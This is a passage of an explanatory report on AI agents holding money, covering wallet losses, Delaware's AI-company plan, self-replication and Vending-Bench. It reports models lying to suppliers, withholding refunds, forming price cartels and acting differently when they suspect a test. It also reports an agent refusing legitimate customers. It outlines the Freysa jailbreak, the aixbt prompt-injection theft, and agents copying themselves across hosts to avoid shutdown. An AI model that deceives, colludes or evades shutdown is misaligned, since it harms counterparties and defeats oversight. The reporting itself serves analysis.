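Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the work with industry, so this argument comes from the plan's sponsors. The plan has met some resistance in Washington. On 26 October, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The law was still a proposal when the journalist Holly Quinn described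 it on 19 November in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026).

The main dispute is over who pays when an agent does harm. Qu and colleagues see a practical case for giving agents limited legal status, since a court needs somebody to fine or order to pay. But they warn that full personhood could protect people who release a harmful agent from liability. They would let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, and they would also hold liable the people who enabled or profited from it.

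Delaware's plan relies more on the company's own capital. If a company with $50,000 caused $200,000 of damage, its victims would be $150,000 short unless they could show that the member had underfunded the company or broken the law. So the capital requirement matters more than the label "legal entity". Funds in a wallet may also be hard to seize, because a court can't move the coins without the key.

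### Freysa and the price of one mistake

In three well-known cases, an agent lost money because of weaknesses in how it or the people running it controlled a wallet. The first was a game. On 22 November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa told it never to transfer its money and invited the public to persuade it to do so. Players paid a fee for each message, and 70% of the fees went into the prize pool. The fee kept rising and reached $444.36 by the end (Willison 2024, *0xfreysa/agent*). The agent's instructions and source code were public.

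*Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (The Block, 2024) reports that, after 481 failed attempts, a player known as p0pular.eth won by persuading Freysa to misinterpret the function that approved transfers. Bitcoinist gives the prize as 13.19 ether, or about $47,000, while Willison puts it at around $45,000. A small change in the price of ether would explain the difference. If the whole pool came from fees, the 195 players paid about $67,000 in total, and about $20,000 of that did not go into the prize.

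The model failed here, while the payment software did what it was designed to do. Freysa had resisted nearly every attempt, but an agent that can give away everything at once has to resist them all. If a model gives in to one attempt in 500, and each attempt is independent, the chance that it gives in at least once in 482 attempts is:

*1 − 0.998⁴⁸² ≈ 62%*

A wallet that released no more than 1% of its contents a day would have limited the loss to about $470 before someone could step in. (It would also have spoiled the game.)

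### The theft from aixbt

aixbt is an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X. On 18 March 2025 it sent 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200, to a thief. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker reportedly got into the dashboard from which aixbt's operator controlled it, and queued two fraudulent prompts telling it to make the transfers.

Marino and Juels describe this as a command injection attack, meaning that the attacker slipped instructions into the text the model reads. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* quotes the account's maintainer as saying it was "not a result of agent manipulation". The two descriptions are closer than they sound, since the theft did use prompts, but the maintainer's is more helpful for assigning blame. Freysa was fooled by a stranger who was openly trying to trick it, whereas aixbt received orders through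 the channel its own operator used. The security of a person's account failed, so a model that was harder to trick might not have helped much, but requiring a second approval from outside the dashboard probably would have.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, Solana's currency, and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers soon created a memecoin named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and arranged for the agent's wallet to receive the trading fees, ForkLog reports. They also gave the agent about 5% of the tokens. Then a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, claiming his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent sent him all of its LOBSTAR, 52,439,283 tokens.

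Estimates of the gift's value range from about $250,000 in Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* to $450,000 in Marino and Juels. The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because few people were buying, so calling this a $450,000 loss greatly overstates the money involved. The tokens had originally been a gift, and the transfer did not include the $50,000 in SOL.

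ChainCatcher reports that Pash blamed a chain of operational errors and ruled out manipulation, while observers suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and got the number wrong by a factor of a thousand. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) describes the errors in more detail. The agent's session had crashed, which erased its record of what it owned but left the wallet working. The agent then mistook its entire balance for a recent purchase.

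The crash is the more convincing explanation, because a misplaced decimal point would have matched the exact number of tokens in the wallet only by coincidence. The main failure was in the software around the model, which restored the agent's ability to pay but not its record of the balance. The model might still have caught the error by checking the balance against earlier transactions. A limit on the size of each transfer would have blocked the payment whatever the cause.

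### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Companies that sell wallets for agents often say that they make agents autonomous, since an agent that can earn and spend can keep itself going. Qu and colleagues have worked out what this would require. They describe four levels. At the first, a person pays for everything. An agent reaches the second when its expected income over some period covers its costs:

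*expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts*

Some services already accept cryptocurrency for model use and server rental, so such an agent could pay its bills without a bank. But its host could still shut it down. At the third level, the agent guards against this by renting more servers and copying itself onto them, including its keys and memory. It survives if it starts new copies faster than hosts remove old ones. For example, if each copy starts another every 20 days on average, the agent will eventually die out if hosts close each copy after 15 days, but the number of copies will tend to grow if they take 30. At the fourth level, the agent also rewrites its own tools and strategies when conditions change.

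Allen and colleagues reply that a wallet by itself provides automation but doesn't make an agent autonomous. They say an agent can be autonomous because it makes its own decisions, as many already do, or because nobody can tamper with it or stop it. A wallet doesn't improve the agent's decisions, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still turn them off. The wallet only lets the agent pay without asking a person each time, which a bank's software can also allow.

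This reply is right about the agents described so far. Qu and colleagues cite Truth Terminal as an early agent that managed its own wallet, but Ayrey controlled the wallet and could shut the bot down. Lobstar Wilde controlled its spending, but Pash could presumably have switched it off at any time. But the reply does not rule out the third level, where no single host can stop the agent. Allen and colleagues themselves treat "unstoppable autonomous agents" as a future danger, so the two papers disagree more about how much a wallet contributes than about what is possible.

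Qu and colleagues also answer the objection that developers have little reason to build something they can't control. They argue that an agent spread over many hosts is less exposed to a single company's ban, which could make it more profitable. Its developer could still collect a share, for example by having each copy send surplus income to a common wallet. They expect such arrangements to appear before fully independent agents, because the developer benefits. A common wallet also gives the developer some control, since an agent can't rent its next server if the developer withdraws its funds.

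The first obstacle for an agent is covering its running costs. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, which can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, or $168 for a full week. An agent on Virtuals whose team keeps 60% of an average $1.80 payment would need about 156 jobs a week to cover that, before paying for servers or failed attempts. Qu and colleagues respond that an agent need not be profitable all the time or at every kind of work. It could run only when it had a paying job, though it would still need to store its memory and keys between jobs.

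The second obstacle is an agent's ability to copy itself. Allen and colleagues cite tests by Black and others in which models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread themselves, but could not complete the whole process. The models had particular trouble with identity checks.

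## Whether more capable models earn more

Newer models have earned far more than older ones in simulated shops, and they complete many more of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Results with real money are less clear. Anthropic's office shop improved between its two phases, but it got better tools and procedures along with better models. The AI Village's agents raised less for charity in 2026 than much weaker models had raised a year earlier. The best evidence comes from Andon Labs' simulated vending machine and a week in which agents traded Anthropic employees' belongings.

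### How the simulated vending machine works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version of the simulation. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them to order stock. If the address belongs to a real wholesaler, the model GPT-4o writes a reply based on facts about that company. The goods arrive a few simulated days after an order. A second agent plays the part of a human worker, who fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash.

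A formula stands in for the customers. For each product, GPT-4o makes up a usual price, the usual sales at that price and an elasticity, which measures how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety in the machine, and adds some randomness. Without those adjustments, the formula is roughly:

*daily sales = usual sales × (1 − elasticity × fraction by which the price exceeds the usual one)*

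Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and has a price elasticity of 1.5, and the agent usually sells ten a day at $2, for a daily profit of $10. At $2.20, 10% more, sales fall by 15% to 8.5 a day and the profit rises to $10.20. At $2.40, sales fall to 7 and the profit to $9.80. An agent that tries a few prices and keeps good records can find the best one.

### From $2,218 to $16,484

In early 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, counting unsold stock. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, and GPT-4o finished with $335, less than it started with. A person who had never seen the task played for five hours with the same tools and reached $844. That run covered about 67 simulated days, fewer than the best models' runs.

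The models were unreliable. Even Sonnet had a run where it sold nothing. Agents often assumed an order had already arrived on the morning of its delivery date, found nothing to put in the machine and treated this as a disaster. In one run Sonnet declared the business closed, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded that a supplier pay it $30,926.50 within one second. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between when a model's memory filled up and when it stopped selling, so a full memory does not seem to explain these breakdowns.

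Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge or send something other than what they promised, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The score is the final bank balance alone. The 2025 scores would be much worse by that measure, because only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini reached a cash balance above the initial $500.

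| When | Leading model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2026 | Gemini 3 | $5,478 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 |

Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the first figure, and *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives the last. Carbon's lead over Astra is smaller than the $1,074 margin Andon gives for Astra's score, so either could be better at running the business. But the rise over the whole period, which Andon puts at $822 a month, is far too large to be chance. Andon finds that the best models keep working steadily all year and get good prices from suppliers, whereas in 2025 every model did much less after about 120 days.

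Compute costs barely affect these results. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts a year's compute at $810 for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. Sol averaged $14,428. After subtracting compute and the initial $500, Sol made about $13,824, nearly as much as Astra's profit of about $14,205.

### When the better model earns less

Some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,950 less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November, with $9,628, even though it leads the Remote Labor Index and was the only model to sell steadily in Andon's test of real online businesses.

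Fable recognized that it was in a simulation and recalled the paper about it, including the three numbers used to calculate each product's sales. According to 新智元, it treated failing suppliers as possible traps and customer complaints as a possible part of the test. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon thinks this caution explains only part of the poor result. Fable also had trouble keeping track of things.

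This kind of suspicion is becoming more common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic says little about how the model's behavior changes as a result, so it is hard to know whether Fable would run a real vending machine better or worse than the simulated one.

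### How far behind people are they?

Andon estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year of Vending-Bench 2, though no one has achieved that score. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* concludes from this estimate that even the best models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person would. Carbon's balance is about 26% of the estimate. The only person who has played was a beginner, who tried the earlier version and lost to Sonnet. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, but the rise has been uneven, with a gain of more than $4,000 between July and September.

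### Lying and price fixing

*AutoVend* (2026), which reviews Vending-Bench and five similar simulations of online shops and a supermarket, points out that a final balance reveals little about how an agent earned it. Some of the money in Vending-Bench came from lying. The instructions tell agents that Andon will judge them solely on their bank balance, and several models took this literally. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then withheld it because "every dollar matters".

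Models could save money immediately by lying to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told a competing supplier that it already paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. In another run, Opus lowered the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and presented the results as what its former distributor had charged. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Because models also misremember prices, Andon calls a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose.

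Price fixing happened mostly in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch on a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three paid $1.50 for a drink. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

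Suppose 30 customers a day want a drink and all of them choose the cheapest machine. If all three agents keep to $2.15, each sells 10 drinks and makes $6.50 a day. If Sol charges a cent less, it sells all 30 and makes $19.20 a day until its rivals notice. If they then all cut their prices to $1.60, each makes $1 a day. Breaking the agreement raises Sol's profit at first, but can leave it with less than it would have made by competing honestly at a moderate price.

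According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements in that test, Sol two and Kimi one. Opus abandoned a deal with Kimi and did not tell it for a week. Andon lists $11,182 as Opus 5's score for running a machine alone, but Vending Times reports it as the highest average balance in the competition, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also describes it as a competition result. The figure is therefore not evidence that breaking agreements helped Opus earn more.

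Honest models have often done just as well. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon found never lied, led the table in September. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). But *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor and earned less. These comparisons are between different models, so they don't show how much any one model gained by lying.

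There is also no steady trend towards or away from honesty. According to Andon, Opus 5 suggested or joined a price cartel in all six Arena games it played. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times but never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

A model's reasons for behaving well also matter. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model rejecting collusion as "risky and probably against the rules", while the older Sonnet 4.5 appealed to ethics. An agent that holds back only for fear of punishment may stop doing so if it thinks nobody is checking. It might also behave better with real customers than with simulated ones. Petersson told reporters that nobody has established whether models can tell the two apart as reliably as people distinguish video games from life.

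### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic gave 69 of its employees an agent each to sell their belongings and buy other people's, with a budget of $100 per agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) explains that Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade and at what price. The agents then haggled over Slack without consulting them.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and items. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In runs B and C, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only the deals in run A were real, but participants learned this only after filling in a survey about all four runs.

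The agents in run A made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One employee received the same model of snowboard he already owned. Another had told her agent to buy itself a present, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid an average of $2.45 less. These differences are 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

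People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's experiment is the best evidence that a better model earns more, because it assigned the models at random and kept the people and goods the same. But the buyer pays the seller's extra $2.68, and nobody would have that advantage if everyone switched to Opus. Everyone could still be better off if Opus led to more deals, but there is little sign that it does. Of the 782 deals across the four runs, the all-Opus run A produced 186, while the other three runs averaged about 199.

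### Why simulated profits have not carried over

All 15 businesses lost money in Andon's three-day online test, which involved real business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing, although an earlier version of the model had made about $41 a day in the simulation.

In the Vending-Bench simulation, the agent has customers from the start. A formula produces sales if the agent stocks the machine with drinks at a reasonable price. The agent doesn't have to advertise, earn anyone's trust or prove its identity to open an account. Wholesalers answer its emails, while the real agents in Bottleneck Labs' test sent 2,797 emails and got no customers. An agent can therefore become much better at Vending-Bench without becoming any better at attracting customers.

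The simulation also leaves out wages. Restocking for an hour a day at $20 an hour would cost $7,300 a year, about half of Astra's simulated profit. At Andon's real vending machines, people may do the ordering and restocking for a fee, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Those machines are still the closest real match to the simulation, since people walk past them every day, and real results have improved most clearly there.

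### Reasons to expect higher earnings

Some of the real businesses were close enough to breaking even that a modest improvement would matter. Rescheck Desk, Fable's permit-report business, would have covered all its costs except compute with two more sales. A business that makes even a small profit can keep going, and its owner can try the same method elsewhere.

Real earnings may not rise as steadily as Vending-Bench scores. The simulation's rules stay fixed while models improve, but websites and email providers can tighten their limits as more agents appear. Human competitors can also use the same models.

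The agents also had little time and money. Many human founders would lose money in their first 77 hours, and Andon didn't include any for comparison. Luna's San Francisco shop had five months and still lost money, but it paid a high rent. A fairer test would give an agent a year and very low fixed costs, as Vending-Bench does, but would also make it find real customers.

Safety rules may also have held agents back. Andon banned them from contacting strangers, and Astra turned away customers it could have served. However, the agents in Bottleneck Labs' test emailed strangers freely under looser rules and still found no customers. Astra's refusal to accept terms of service may be a better example of lost income, and its owner could easily change that refusal.

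### Reasons to expect lower earnings

Successes get more publicity than failures, which probably distorts stories about memecoins and trading the most. The bias is weaker in planned tests, where the organisers publish every result.

Novelty and unpaid help also make the early results look better, and both could disappear. But agents may depend on them less as they improve. Claudius now needs less help with purchases, and Fable's customers apparently didn't come for the novelty.

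Competition between copies is a more lasting problem. Anyone can run the same model, so a good business idea that occurs to one copy will probably occur to others. Suppose an agent finds a product for which each ad click is worth $2.54 and costs $1.50, so it makes $1.04 per click. If ten copies find the same product, they will bid against each other until the price is close to $2.54, and Google will get most of the profit.

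Competition had a milder effect in the Arena. In September, GPT-6 Sol made 27% less there than it did alone, Grok 4.7 25% less and Opus 5.5 12% less. But there were only three competitors, each running a different model. Copies of a model could avoid some competition by choosing different products, and an owner could accept a small profit from each of a thousand agents. Each agent would still have to cover the cost of its own compute. At $1 an hour for a cheap model, an agent that earned $5 a day from its own small market could afford to work only five hours a day.
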